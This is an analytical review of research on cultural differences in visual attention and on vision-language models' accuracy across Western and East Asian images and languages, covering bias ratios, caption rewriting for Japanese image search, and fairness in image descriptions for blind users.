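The background-swap test from the fish experiment is easy to adapt. The model receives a series of pictures and is then asked whether various objects appeared in them, with some objects shown on new backgrounds. If models performed like the people in that experiment, a new background would reduce accuracy more with Japanese prompts than with English ones. Because a model may still have the original pictures in its context and can compare them directly, the test needs many similar objects. Otherwise, nearly every answer will be correct.

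It also has to separate recognition from a tendency to answer "new", as Evans and colleagues did with people. If $H$ is the share of old objects that the model calls old and $F$ the share of new objects that it calls old, a standard measure of recognition is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With $H$ = 0.90 and $F$ = 0.10, $d'$ is 2.56. Suppose that new backgrounds lower these shares to 0.80 and 0.05. The model now misses twice as many old objects, but $d'$ is 2.49, almost unchanged. It has become more cautious about answering "old", and its memory for the objects is about as good as before.

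For change detection, the model gets two pictures and has to find the difference, for instance by naming a square in a grid. In the human experiments, East Asians were better than Americans at finding changes in the context. The corresponding pattern in a model is an interaction between language and type of change. If a model finds 80% of object changes and 60% of context changes in English, and 75% and 70% in Japanese, the gap narrows from 20 points to 5, a 15-point shift towards context. A model that is simply worse at Japanese should miss more changes of both kinds. Some pairs should have no change, so that a model can't do well by always reporting one.

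### The framed-line test

The framed-line test measures how well people can use or ignore context, and it involves almost no objects or scenery. Kitayama, Duffy and colleagues (2003), in *Perceiving an Object and Its Context in Different Cultures*, showed participants a square frame with a vertical line hanging from the middle of its top edge. The participants then walked to another table and drew a line in a second frame of the same or a different size.

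In the absolute task, the new line had to be as long as the original, so people had to ignore the frames. In the relative task, the line had to fill the same proportion of the frame, so they had to use them. When the first frame was 89 mm high with a 62 mm line, and the second frame was 179 mm high, the correct answer was 62 mm in the absolute task and 62/89 × 179, or about 125 mm, in the relative task.

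Twenty students at Kyoto University and twenty at the University of Chicago did both tasks.

| Average error | Absolute task | Relative task |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese students | 6.05 mm | 4.52 mm |
| American students | 3.71 mm | 6.35 mm |

Each group was better at a different task. By the measure used for the change-detection experiments, this interaction explains about 39% of the variation, a large effect for such a small sample. When both frames were the same size, the two tasks had the same correct answer, yet the Japanese students' average error was 7.1 mm in the absolute task and 4.0 mm in the relative one. The instructions alone must have changed how they approached the line.

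The second study had 111 participants, including Americans studying in Japan and Japanese studying in Chicago. Where people took the test had a larger effect than where they came from, at about 35% against 9%. Americans who had been in Japan for at most four months resembled the Japanese, even though their instructions were in English. This is evidence against the language of the instructions being the main cause. But the experimenter was always a local, and students who choose to go abroad may differ from those who stay at home.

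A later study suggests that the difference appears during childhood. *Development of cultural strategies of attention in North American and Japanese children* (2009) reports cultural differences in children over 6 but not in those aged 4 to 6.

Related tests give weaker support for cultural differences. Willey and Liu (2022), in *Re-assessing the role of culture*, found no difference in the rod-and-frame test between participants of East Asian and Western European descent. They found the usual difference between women and men, so their test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a comparison of American and Chinese participants that found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion, where surrounding circles make a circle look larger or smaller. The groups differed on tasks that relied more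 on attention and interpretation. It would therefore be unwise to treat the 2003 result as a firm standard for models.

### Whether a model can judge a line

For a model, the cultural pattern would be a larger gap between absolute and relative errors in Japanese than in English:

$$I=(E_{\text{abs}}-E_{\text{rel}})_{\text{Japanese}}-(E_{\text{abs}}-E_{\text{rel}})_{\text{English}}.$$

For the students in the first study, $I$ was (6.05 − 4.52) − (3.71 − 6.35) = 4.17 mm. A researcher can detect a difference this small only in a model that judges lengths quite accurately.

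In a battery of 51 visual tests in late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better than people at recognising objects, but much worse at simple judgements such as comparing the length or orientation of lines. Newer models may well do better, but a researcher should check this before running the test. Random errors average out over enough trials, but a consistent tendency to draw lines too long in large frames would look like sensitivity to context, whatever the language of the prompt.

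Illusions are a poor test of what a model attends to, because the model could recognise a famous figure and give the textbook answer without comparing the lines. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), for example, includes questions about whether two horizontal lines in the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions are equal in length. Plain lines of random lengths are safer. Even then, a model that can write and run code could measure the pixels and make almost no errors in either task.

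In the framed-line test, both frames also have to appear on canvases of the same size. Gemma 3 resizes every image to the same dimensions, so if the images were cropped to the frames' edges, the frames would become equally large and the absolute task would be impossible. No study seems to have given a VLM this test in more than one language.

### Perception tests in many languages

The closest existing work tests how models interpret space. People can describe something as "to the right of the car" from their own point of view or from the car's, and speakers of different languages may prefer different conventions. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's answers favored the viewer's perspective in nearly all of the 109 languages tested. The exceptions were several languages with little training data, including Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, where its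 answers were close to random.

Changing the prompt language therefore didn't give the model a new way of interpreting space. The exceptions also matter for attention tests, because a model's poor command of a language can produce a different result that has nothing to do with culture. Japanese and Chinese are much better represented in training data, but researchers should still confirm that the model understands the task equally well in each language.

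Naming a culture in the prompt can also change a model's answers. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) tested models on street scenes with a neutral prompt and with seven regional cultural framings, and the framings changed both the descriptions and the ratings. A model told whose viewpoint to take can draw on training data about that group, including published findings about Japanese and American attention. A test of prompt language should therefore leave nationality out of the instructions. It should also extend Hu and colleagues' design by testing several models from each country in each of several languages.

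## Accuracy on Western and East Asian images and emotion labels

A model may make more mistakes on pictures from some parts of the world than on others, regardless of what it attends to. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) measured this gap for Western and East Asian material and tried to trace it to the text models learn from. They presented the work at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

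The paper opens with the psychologists' claim about attention, but its experiments measure accuracy. In one test question, the model has to identify a plate of youtiao, Chinese sticks of fried dough. A model that never learned what youtiao looks like will get this wrong even if it puts nearly all its attention weight on the dough. The theory of holistic attention also doesn't predict whose toothbrushes a model will recognise. A gap in accuracy matters for fairness, but it is poor evidence of how a model divides its attention between focal objects and backgrounds.

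### Three tasks and a ratio

The first task uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of 289 types of household objects from homes around the world. The model tries to identify the object in a photograph, and a model judge compares its answer with the label.

The second task has questions with four possible answers. Most of the Western questions come from A-OKVQA, for which English-speaking crowdworkers wrote questions, such as how a cake is decorated, about COCO photographs. The East Asian questions come from CVQA, whose annotators chose culturally relevant pictures from their own countries. For both tasks, Ananthram and colleagues compared English-speaking countries with China, and also made a broader comparison that added other Western European and Asian countries.

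In the third task, the model names the emotion that an artwork evokes. The labels come from ArtELingo, for which five English speakers and five Chinese speakers labelled each work. The researchers kept labels on which at least three of the five speakers in a group agreed. Most of the artists were Western, so this task tests which group's reaction a model predicts rather than which culture's pictures it recognises. The most informative works are those that one group mostly labelled with a positive emotion and the other with a negative one.

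The Western bias ratio compares a model's scores $A$ on the two halves of a task:

$$B=\frac{A_{\text{West}}}{A_{\text{East Asia}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no gap, and 2 means the model scores twice as high on the Western half. The ratio can make a gap look small when both scores are high. One model named 81.2% of the objects from English-speaking countries and 72.1% of those from China, which gives a ratio of 1.13, but its error rate was 48% higher on the Chinese objects. The ratio can also fall only because a model gets worse at the Western half.

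### Results for existing models

Ananthram and colleagues tested six open models with English prompts and five of them also with Chinese prompts. They report that over 90% of the results on each task showed a Western bias. In their published scores, 60 of the 66 ratios are above 1, including all 22 for question answering but only 19 of 22 (86%) each for objects and artworks.

Chinese prompts lowered the ratio in 15 of 30 comparisons. In 13 of those 15, the model also did worse on the East Asian half, and the ratio fell only because the Western score dropped further. For example, Qwen-VL's ratio for household objects in the narrow comparison fell from 1.15 to 0.95, while its accuracy on Chinese objects fell from 60.8% to 54.1%. A version of LLaVA had the largest reduction on household objects, from 1.15 to 0.90, because in Chinese it named only about 0.4% of the objects from either region.

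The artworks have a similar problem. With Chinese prompts, all five models scored between 3% and 6% on the full set, while guessing at random among eight emotions would be right about 12% of the time. Ratios of such low scores show little except that these models could hardly do the task in Chinese.

### The same recipe with two base language models

Existing models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap, so Ananthram and colleagues built their own. Each combined the same CLIP vision encoder with one of two 7-billion-parameter base language models, Meta's Llama 2 or Baichuan 2 from the Chinese company Baichuan. Both language models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mixture of the two.

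The researchers connected the encoder to the language model using about 595,000 captioned images and 158,000 examples of instructions about images. They trained one version of each model on the English texts, one on a machine translation into Chinese, and one on half of each. They prompted the single-language versions in the language of their image–text training and the mixed versions in both.

The table shows accuracy on the Western and East Asian halves, with the ratio in brackets. The questions are from the narrow comparison, and the artworks are the ones on which the two groups disagreed.

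| Base model | Image–text training | Prompt | Questions | Disputed artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English | English | 64.4% / 43.4% (1.48) | 24.9% / 7.2% (3.45) |
| Baichuan 2 | English | English | 62.0% / 42.8% (1.45) | 24.1% / 8.9% (2.71) |
| Llama 2 | Chinese | Chinese | 51.0% / 34.1% (1.50) | 20.7% / 8.4% (2.47) |
| Baichuan 2 | Chinese | Chinese | 55.5% / 47.6% (1.17) | 30.6% / 24.9% (1.23) |
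| Llama 2 | Mixed | English | 52.1% / 36.3% (1.44) | 22.0% / 5.0% (4.39) |
| Baichuan 2 | Mixed | English | 56.5% / 38.3% (1.48) | 22.1% / 4.0% (5.50) |
| Llama 2 | Mixed | Chinese | 48.5% / 30.5% (1.59) | 18.5% / 8.7% (2.12) |
| Baichuan 2 | Mixed | Chinese | 51.9% / 43.4% (1.20) | 28.8% / 24.2% (1.19) |

With Chinese prompts, replacing Llama 2 with Baichuan 2 lowered the ratio from 1.50 to 1.17 for questions (p = .044) and from 2.47 to 1.23 for disputed artworks (p < .001). Accuracy rose on both sets of questions, by 13.5 points on those about China and 4.5 points on the Western ones, and the mixed versions show the same pattern. In the broader comparison of questions, the reduction from 1.29 to 1.16 was not significant (p = .218).

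The evidence is much weaker with English prompts. The ratio for questions barely moved. For disputed artworks it fell from 3.45 to 2.71, which Ananthram and colleagues count as a reduction in bias, but the p-value is .081. On the full set of artworks, the drop from 2.20 to 1.98 was significant, but the difference reverses after mixed training, when Baichuan 2 has the higher ratio on both the full set (3.39 against 2.65) and the disputed works. Whether Chinese text makes a model less Western even when it answers in English therefore depends on which versions one compares.

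The results for household objects don't fit the general conclusion either. Baichuan 2's ratio rose from 1.07 with English prompts to 1.19 with Chinese prompts (p = .035), and its accuracy fell on both halves.

### The jump from 2.71 to 5.50

For Baichuan 2 with English prompts, mixed training lowered accuracy on disputed artworks from 24.1% to 22.1% for the English speakers' labels and from 8.9% to 4.0% for the Chinese speakers' labels. The ratio between the two doubled, from 2.71 to 5.50, but the gap grew only from 15.2 to 18.1 percentage points. When the lower score is close to zero, a small change in it can change the ratio substantially.

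The higher ratio isn't obviously worse, either. An answer that matches one group's label for a disputed artwork can't match the other's, so a model that reproduced English speakers' reactions in English and Chinese speakers' reactions in Chinese would have a ratio far above 1 in English and far below 1 in Chinese. Ananthram and colleagues interpret the result as a closer tie between the prompt language and its speakers' perspective. But none of their models had a ratio far below 1 in Chinese. Even Baichuan 2 with Chinese prompts matched the English speakers' labels slightly more often.

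A tendency to give positive answers could also produce a ratio above 1. *Jury Duty* (2026) compares models' ratings with those of American and Chinese people and reports that the models almost never give the lowest two scores. On Chinese images, this brings the models closer to the Chinese raters, who were more generous than the Americans, so apparent agreement with a culture may come from rarely giving low scores. Similarly, if English speakers gave the positive label to most of the disputed artworks, a model that nearly always answers "contentment" or "awe" would look Western. Counting the works English speakers liked separately from those Chinese speakers liked would show whether this explains the ratio.

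Ananthram and colleagues also conclude that bilingual image–text training can't replace large amounts of Chinese text. Their experiment supports this only for translated captions, because all the Chinese text in the image–text training was machine-translated from English. *MELLA* (2025) argues that linguistic skill alone can't give a model cultural knowledge, which depends on whether the training data includes pictures of culturally important things paired with native text. The two positions are compatible, since a model could learn about youtiao from Chinese articles, captioned Chinese photographs, or both.

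### Hidden states

To find out why Baichuan 2 did better in Chinese, the researchers examined the models' hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They used the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final step too early. If $h_\ell$ is a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally converts the last state into scores for words, then

$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

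gives the words that the state would produce if the model stopped there. They did this for the disputed artworks and kept every token with a probability above 40%.

Llama 2's states decoded almost entirely to English words, even in the version trained and prompted in Chinese. At layer 26, they decoded to 46,590 English words and no Chinese ones, compared with 17,342 English and 10,140 Chinese words in the corresponding Baichuan 2 model. Llama 2's vocabulary may explain part of this, because its 32,000 tokens leave less room for Chinese words than Baichuan 2's 125,000.

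The researchers then measured how similar the decoded words were to the reasons annotators had given for their labels. They divided the similarity to English speakers' reasons by the similarity to Chinese speakers' reasons. At layer 31, with Chinese prompts, the ratio was 1.51 for Llama 2 and 1.11 for Baichuan 2. With English prompts, where both models' states decoded to English words, the ratios were 1.57 and 1.16. The English results are better evidence that the models have different associations, since words decoded in Chinese might resemble Chinese speakers' reasons just because the language is the same.

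The data support a weaker version of Ananthram and colleagues' conclusion that Baichuan 2 uses culturally Chinese associations and Llama 2 doesn't. From layer 16 on, the decoded words were closer to the English speakers' reasons in both models, and Baichuan 2's advantage in Chinese appears only in roughly the last ten layers. The researchers also didn't alter the models' internal states to see whether the answers changed, so the analysis shows only a correlation between decoded words and answers.

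### Difficulty, income and other differences

A ratio above 1 may mean that the Western half of a task is easier. This is a serious concern for the questions, because in the narrow comparison every Western question comes from A-OKVQA and every Chinese one from CVQA. CVQA's annotators looked for culturally specific pictures, while A-OKVQA's wrote about ordinary COCO photographs, so the A-OKVQA questions might be easier for anyone, including Chinese people.

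Comparing matched models reduces the problem. Suppose that a model's accuracy on each half is its ability $a$ multiplied by a factor $k$ for how easy the questions are. For Llama 2 (L) and Baichuan 2 (B), the easiness factors then cancel:

$$\frac{B_L}{B_B}=\frac{a_{L,W}k_W/(a_{L,E}k_E)}{a_{B,W}k_W/(a_{B,E}k_E)}=\frac{a_{L,W}/a_{L,E}}{a_{B,W}/a_{B,E}}.$$

With Chinese prompts this is 1.50/1.17, or about 1.28. Llama 2's Western advantage is 28% larger than Baichuan 2's, however hard the questions are.

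The cancellation is only approximate because random guessing is right a quarter of the time. After subtracting 25 points from each score, the ratios with Chinese prompts are 2.86 for Llama 2 and 1.35 for Baichuan 2, so correcting for guessing makes the effect of the base model larger. With English prompts, the ratios are 2.14 and 2.08, so the base model still has hardly any effect.

For household objects, income is a rival explanation. The *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) notes that Dollar Street covers households with monthly incomes from about \$27 to \$19,671, and that its label "bed" can refer to a straw mat. Ananthram and colleagues didn't match the homes by income, so if the Asian homes were poorer on average, a model might do worse on them because of poverty rather than culture. Better vision models don't necessarily remove income gaps in accuracy. *STAMP* (2026) finds that stronger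 architectures improve accuracy on all Dollar Street households, but by more percentage points on the richer ones.

The judge also adds some uncertainty. For answers in Chinese, it agreed with native speakers on 92% of a sample of objects from China but only 82% of those from the United States. Such disagreements could shift a ratio that is close to 1.

The experiment also does not fully isolate the effect of the training text's language. Baichuan 2 and Llama 2 also differ in vocabulary, the topics their training text covers and how their developers tuned them to follow instructions, and neither company has published all the details. Because the experiment uses only one model of each kind, it has the same limit as a comparison of one American model with one Chinese model. A stronger test would be to train several base models from scratch, varying only the share of Chinese text.

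### Emotion labels in 2026

The scores above come from older models, and current models score higher. According to *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), GPT-5 answered 74.7% of CVQA's questions correctly without being told the country, compared with 48.7% for the best model in the original CVQA paper.

In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) came closest to updating the artwork task. They combined part of ArtELingo with new labels for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Islamic art, and tested 16 models. Unlike Ananthram and colleagues, they told each model which group's emotion to predict, and they prompted it in that group's language.

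| Model | English labels | Chinese labels | Arabic labels | English ÷ Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2% | 51.3% | 33.0% | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2% | 50.8% | 39.6% | 1.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 41.8% | 32.0% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.6% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 1.49 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.3% | 54.3% | 30.3% | 1.04 |

All 16 models did best on the English labels, with ratios from 1.04 to 3.09. The Chinese labels aren't inherently harder to predict. Chinese annotators agreed with each other more than English speakers did, and after training on the dataset's labels, Qwen3.6 scored higher on the Chinese ones (76.9%) than on the English ones (67.2%).

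Part of the gap comes from the prompt language, but the effect is the opposite of what Ananthram and colleagues hoped for. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3.6 about Chinese viewers in English instead of Chinese, its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.6%. With English prompts for both groups, its gap shrinks from 18.9 points to 7.9. A Chinese company makes Qwen, so a lack of Chinese training text probably doesn't explain its poor results in Chinese.

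Another test suggests that the models were partly unfamiliar with how the Chinese annotators used the labels. Adding randomly chosen, unrelated notes about Chinese viewers' emotions raised the same model's accuracy on the Chinese labels by 16 points, to 55.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the notes showing which emotions are common in the dataset, information that can raise accuracy without changing how a model perceives any artwork.

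A similar gap appears in art critique. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 13 of 15 models wrote critiques that scored higher for Western art than for Chinese art. The gap was larger when only landscapes were compared, so a different mix of genres doesn't explain it. GPT-5.2 had almost no gap.

### Knowledge of everyday life

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares regions more fairly by using the same 313 question templates for all 16 of them. The templates cover topics such as food, sport and holidays. In one version, a model is given a generated picture of an item, such as a food, and chooses the region it belongs to. In another, the question names the item without a picture. All the questions are in English, and the table gives the average accuracy of 12 models.

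| Region | With a picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| China | 82.2% | 67.8% |
| United Kingdom | 81.2% | 70.0% |
| United States | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| South Korea | 78.2% | 67.0% |
| Spain | 72.9% | 55.2% |
| Ethiopia | 64.7% | 37.5% |
| North Korea | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| Algeria | 53.3% | 36.8% |

With pictures, the ratio of accuracy for the United States to accuracy for China is 0.98, so the Western advantage over China disappears. In text, the ratio is 1.14. The pictures may reveal the region, because the image generator was given the region and could have added a typical street or kitchen behind the food. The models would then be recognising the background rather than the custom.

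The largest gaps now involve regions other than East Asia. *GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on traditions from 144 countries. On open questions about images, the largest open models averaged 24.0% for Western Europe and North America and 9.3% for sub-Saharan Africa, while Asia and the Pacific was among the highest-scoring regions. The differences mostly disappeared on easier tasks. *ValueGround* (2026), which tests whether models can link a country's values to images, reports accuracy of 68.8% for the United States, 58.9% for India and 58.1% for Mexico. These results fit Ananthram and colleagues' prediction that the bias against China would be smaller than the bias against cultures with less text online.

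Models struggle with social norms everywhere. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of images that differ in one detail. For example, a plate given as a gift in Japan has four fish in one image and three in the other (four sounds like "death" in Japanese). The model has to judge whether each image follows a local norm, breaks one or has no special meaning. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got both images right for 25.3% of pairs, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Models did worst on countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5.2's score from 22.7% to 45.3%, so it had trouble both recognising the details and knowing the norms.

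### When the usual order reverses

The ranking of regions is completely different for museum objects. *Polytropos* (2026) reports that models named the right culture for 80.0% of East Asian objects, 54.6% of European ones and 25.0% of those from the Americas. The Western bias ratio for Europe against East Asia would be 0.68, but a preference for East Asia is an unlikely explanation. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) offers a better one from a similar test. It suggests that models go by the style an object resembles, so objects with a distinctive regional style are easier to place, whichever region they come from. For example, one model correctly named the American maker of a porcelain dish but still assigned the dish to European culture.

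Accuracy also varies widely within East Asia. *EuraGovExam* (2026), which uses images of civil-service exam questions, finds that every model did better on questions from Taiwan than on those from Japan. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) reports CVQA scores for LLaVA-1.5, one of the models Ananthram and colleagues tested, of 51.0% for South Korea, 35.0% for Japan and 29.8% for Mongolia. The same model scored 52.5% for Norway and 67.0% for Spain. Its ratio of Western to East Asian accuracy could therefore range from 1.03 to 2.25, depending on which country represents each region.

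## Training on captions closer to native speakers' own, and what fairness requires

A model can recognise everything in a photograph and still fail to retrieve it when a Japanese user's search mentions things that the model's training captions leave out. Developers often produce non-English captions by translating English ones, because large collections of native-speaker captions are rare. The translations carry over what English speakers chose to mention. In *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) tried to bring English captions closer to those of native speakers of the target language before translating them.

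### Rewriting captions before translation

The method needs many photographs with English captions and a smaller reference set with captions in both languages. For Japanese, the researchers used 73,117 COCO photographs for training and another 9,666 for reference, with Japanese captions from STAIR. They processed each training photograph as follows:

1. Find the most similar photograph in the reference set by comparing image vectors.
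2. Take an English and a Japanese caption of that similar photograph, and translate the Japanese one into English.
3. Give both to Llama 3.2, a vision-language model from Meta, along with the training photograph and its English caption, and have it change the caption in the same way.
4. Translate the rewritten caption into Japanese.
5. Train an image-search model on the photographs, picking at random between the plain translation and the rewritten caption each time.

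In one example, the English caption of the reference photograph mentions a person riding a snowboard down a hill, and the Japanese caption adds the person's blue clothing. For a photograph of a skier, Llama then wrote "A person wearing a red hat is skiing on the snow". Clothing is a detail of the focal person, so a gain from adding it is not evidence that Japanese captions favour the background.

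### How much of the gap the rewrites close

The search model, mCLIP, matches images with sentences in several languages but doesn't write captions. Buettner and colleagues used it to search for captions by image and for images by caption, and measured how often the right match was in the top one, five or ten results. Mean recall is the average of these six percentages. All the test captions came from native speakers.

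| Training captions | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|
| None (mCLIP as released) | 21.9 | 26.5 |
| Translated from English | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| Translations plus paraphrases | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Translations plus rewrites based on the image | 40.4 | 38.2 |
| Translations plus targeted rewrites | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Translations plus all three | 42.0 | – |
| Native-speaker captions | 44.7 | 38.8 |

If $M$ is mean recall, the share of the gap between translated and native captions that a method closes is

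$$\frac{M_{\text{method}}-M_{\text{translated}}}{M_{\text{native}}-M_{\text{translated}}}.$$

For Japanese, this is 2.7/6.2, or 44%, for targeted rewrites and 3.5/6.2, or 56%, for all three kinds together.

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the Japanese examples. Paraphrases made without looking at the image close 27% of the gap, and rewrites based on the image alone close 31%, so the examples add about 13 percentage points. The model trained on rewrites also had two to four captions of each photograph, while the model trained on native captions had one. The gap might have been wider with more native captions per photograph.

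Some of the gain from the Japanese examples may come from matching STAIR's conventions, because the reference and test captions both come from that collection. Crossmodal-3600 has different writers and instructions. On its Japanese captions, targeted rewrites still had the highest mean recall, at 64.7, but rewrites without Japanese examples reached 64.2, and translation alone reached 61.8. As a control, replacing the Japanese caption in step 2 with a second English caption would test how much any example of another person's wording helps.

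### Translation quality and other languages

In German, targeted rewrites closed the whole gap, but it was only 1.4 points wide. *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception* (Buettner and Kovashka, 2024) had earlier reported a 5-point gap, with a mean recall of 33.4 for machine-translated captions and 38.4 for native German ones. Captions by professional translators reached 36.8, so about two thirds of that gap came from translation quality. Buettner and Kovashka attribute the remaining 1.6 points to differences in perception.

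In the later study, they let the translation software write longer sentences, which improved the translations. They also changed the training settings, so the two German gaps aren't strictly comparable. They didn't test professional translations into Japanese, so poor machine translation could account for an unknown part of the 6.2 points.

Buettner and colleagues found that, for the model trained on Japanese text, rewrites modelled on Japanese captions raised mean recall on Chinese captions from 51.9 to 54.4, while rewrites without Japanese examples raised it to 54.8. If Japanese and Chinese speakers shared a way of describing pictures, the Japanese examples should have been especially useful for searches in Chinese. For Czech, recall was 44.2 with the Japanese examples and 45.6 without them. For French, it was 0.1 points higher with them, which suggests that some of these differences are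 due to chance.

Counts of what people mention don't show a consistent East Asian style either. In Crossmodal-3600, Buettner and Kovashka found an average of 275 mentions of trees in the East Asian languages, 271 in the European ones and about 580 in Hindi and Bengali. Mountains averaged 218 mentions in the East Asian languages and 171 in the European ones.

### The hardest cases

Buettner and colleagues also collected the cases in which the model trained on native captions had the right match in its first ten results and the model trained on translations did not. In the Japanese cases, mean recall was 15.1 with targeted rewrites and 58.9 with native captions. Taken alone, these figures suggest rewriting hardly helps where cultural differences are greatest.

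However, the researchers selected the cases by the two models' results. Within the first ten results, the translation-trained model therefore scores 0% and the native-trained one 100% by construction. Any two models disagree on some cases, and there must also be cases that only the translation-trained model got right. Their share follows from the published scores. Searching from image to caption, only the native-trained model succeeded in 1,409 of 10,668 Japanese cases, or 13.2%. Its overall success rate in the first ten results was 61.4%, against 54.5% for the other model, so the translation-trained model alone succeeded in about

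$$13.2-(61.4-54.5)=6.3\%.$$

The same calculation for German gives 9.3% and 7.4%. Many of the hardest cases, especially in German, probably reflect ordinary variation between models and have little to do with native speakers' perception. Targeted rewrites put the right caption in the first ten results for 32.0% of the Japanese cases, but paraphrases did so for 26.6%.

### Four meanings of fairness

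The case for training image search on native speakers' captions is straightforward, because the model has to match the words users type to pictures. Buettner and colleagues found that some Japanese captions describe a sandwich as bread with meat. Someone who types those words should find sandwiches, and the model doesn't have to infer anything about the person to return them. It is harder to say what would be fair for an app that describes pictures to a blind person, because the app has to choose what to mention.

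For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used such apps. One of them, a native Khmer speaker, owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a crowned dancer from Khmer culture. Microsoft's Seeing AI app described the picture as an animal. Culturally fair image understanding could mean at least four things for this T-shirt.

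| Meaning of fairness | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The app misidentifies Khmer figures no more often than familiar American ones. |
| Mentioning what people from the culture would mention | The app names the Apsara and her crown, where "a woman in a costume" would also be correct. |
| Covering more of the scene for everyone | Every user also hears about the shirt's colour, its pattern and whatever is around it. |
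| Letting the user choose | The user decides how much to hear and can ask about the figure or the background. |

Equal accuracy is the least controversial of these, and the interviews describe several cases where apps fell short of it. Seeing AI and another app couldn't read Korean text for one person, and someone shopping at a Mexican store could spend minutes looking for a barcode and then find that the app didn't recognise the product. The interviews took place in 2023 and current models may do better, but newer models are still more accurate for some countries than for others.

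A model can meet this standard by being equally vague about everyone. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), about a third of the captions that two models wrote for culturally specific photographs were accurate but generic, leaving out details such as the names of symbols or cultural figures. Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, report that in Be My Eyes, another app for blind people, GPT-4 described sambar, a Tamil stew of lentils and vegetables, as a soup with vegetables "and possibly meats". A Tamil user would probably want the name, and a vegetarian might wrongly avoid the dish.

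### What blind people want described

Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 60 people who had reported impaired vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated cultural information in captions 4.1 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance on average. These ratings support naming the Apsara or the sambar, but not giving users from one country more background than users from another. The survey reports averages only for the whole group, and it asked about cultural information, not the balance between focal object and context. Nobody seems to have asked blind people in Japan and the United States whether they want different amounts of background.

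Native-speaker captions are also an imperfect guide to what blind users want. The people who captioned COCO and STAIR could see the photographs and weren't writing for someone who had taken a picture to find out what was in front of them. *CANVAS* (2026), which summarizes research on this subject, notes that models trained on conventional collections do poorly on photographs taken by blind people. A model that imitated Japanese captions perfectly would tell a blind Japanese user what a sighted Japanese person thought worth writing down.

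Gonzalez Penuela (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, used a method much like that of Buettner and colleagues, but the system finds similar photographs that blind people took and uses their questions about them to guide a new description. For a food package, it might mention whether the nutritional information is visible. These descriptions answered the user's actual question in 70 of 92 cases. Three raters preferred them to ordinary descriptions in 50 of 92 comparisons, which is too close to half to establish a preference.

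Describing more of the scene for everyone appears to avoid cultural judgements. It could also correct an omission, since *CIC* (2024) reports that captioning models describe the background in little detail and so miss cultural elements such as architecture. According to Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), one set of guidelines already recommends describing the foreground, the background, colours and the orientation of objects.

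But a longer description takes longer to hear, and participants in Karamolegkou and colleagues' survey tended to prefer short captions. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), preferences between detail and brevity were mixed. More detail also creates more chances for mistakes. If each detail independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% for a description with five details and 40% for one with 25. Blind users often can't check a description against the picture, and *CANVAS* cites evidence that they put too much trust in captions phrased with certainty. Alharbi and colleagues' participants had learned to check the apps by touch, with other devices or by asking sighted people. One participant noticed that an app had named brands of drink that a familiar bar didn't sell.

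People also want different things from an image description depending on why they are looking at the picture. Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about this, treating each situation as a combination of the person's goal and the place where the image appears. An earlier study compared seven kinds of source, including news, shopping and dating sites. According to Microsoft's summary, it found that people want different content for the same image depending on where they find it. The same person may want to hear about the fabric of a T-shirt in an online shop and about the dancer on it in a friend's photograph. If one person's wants vary this much, nationality can't be a very good guide to them.

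This favours letting the user choose. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision people heard short descriptions that they could extend. But people can't ask about a shrine behind a motorcycle if they don't know it's there. The short description has to mention enough for them to know what to ask about, so the designer still has to decide what comes first.

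### The case for adapting to culture

Someone has to make that decision, and leaving culture out of it doesn't make the result neutral. A model trained mostly on English captions gives everyone descriptions of what English speakers tended to mention. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* warns that this could produce a "perceptual monoculture", in which one group's way of describing pictures becomes the standard for all. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants similarly objected that apps promising to see for blind people treat seeing as objective, when it involves interpretation.

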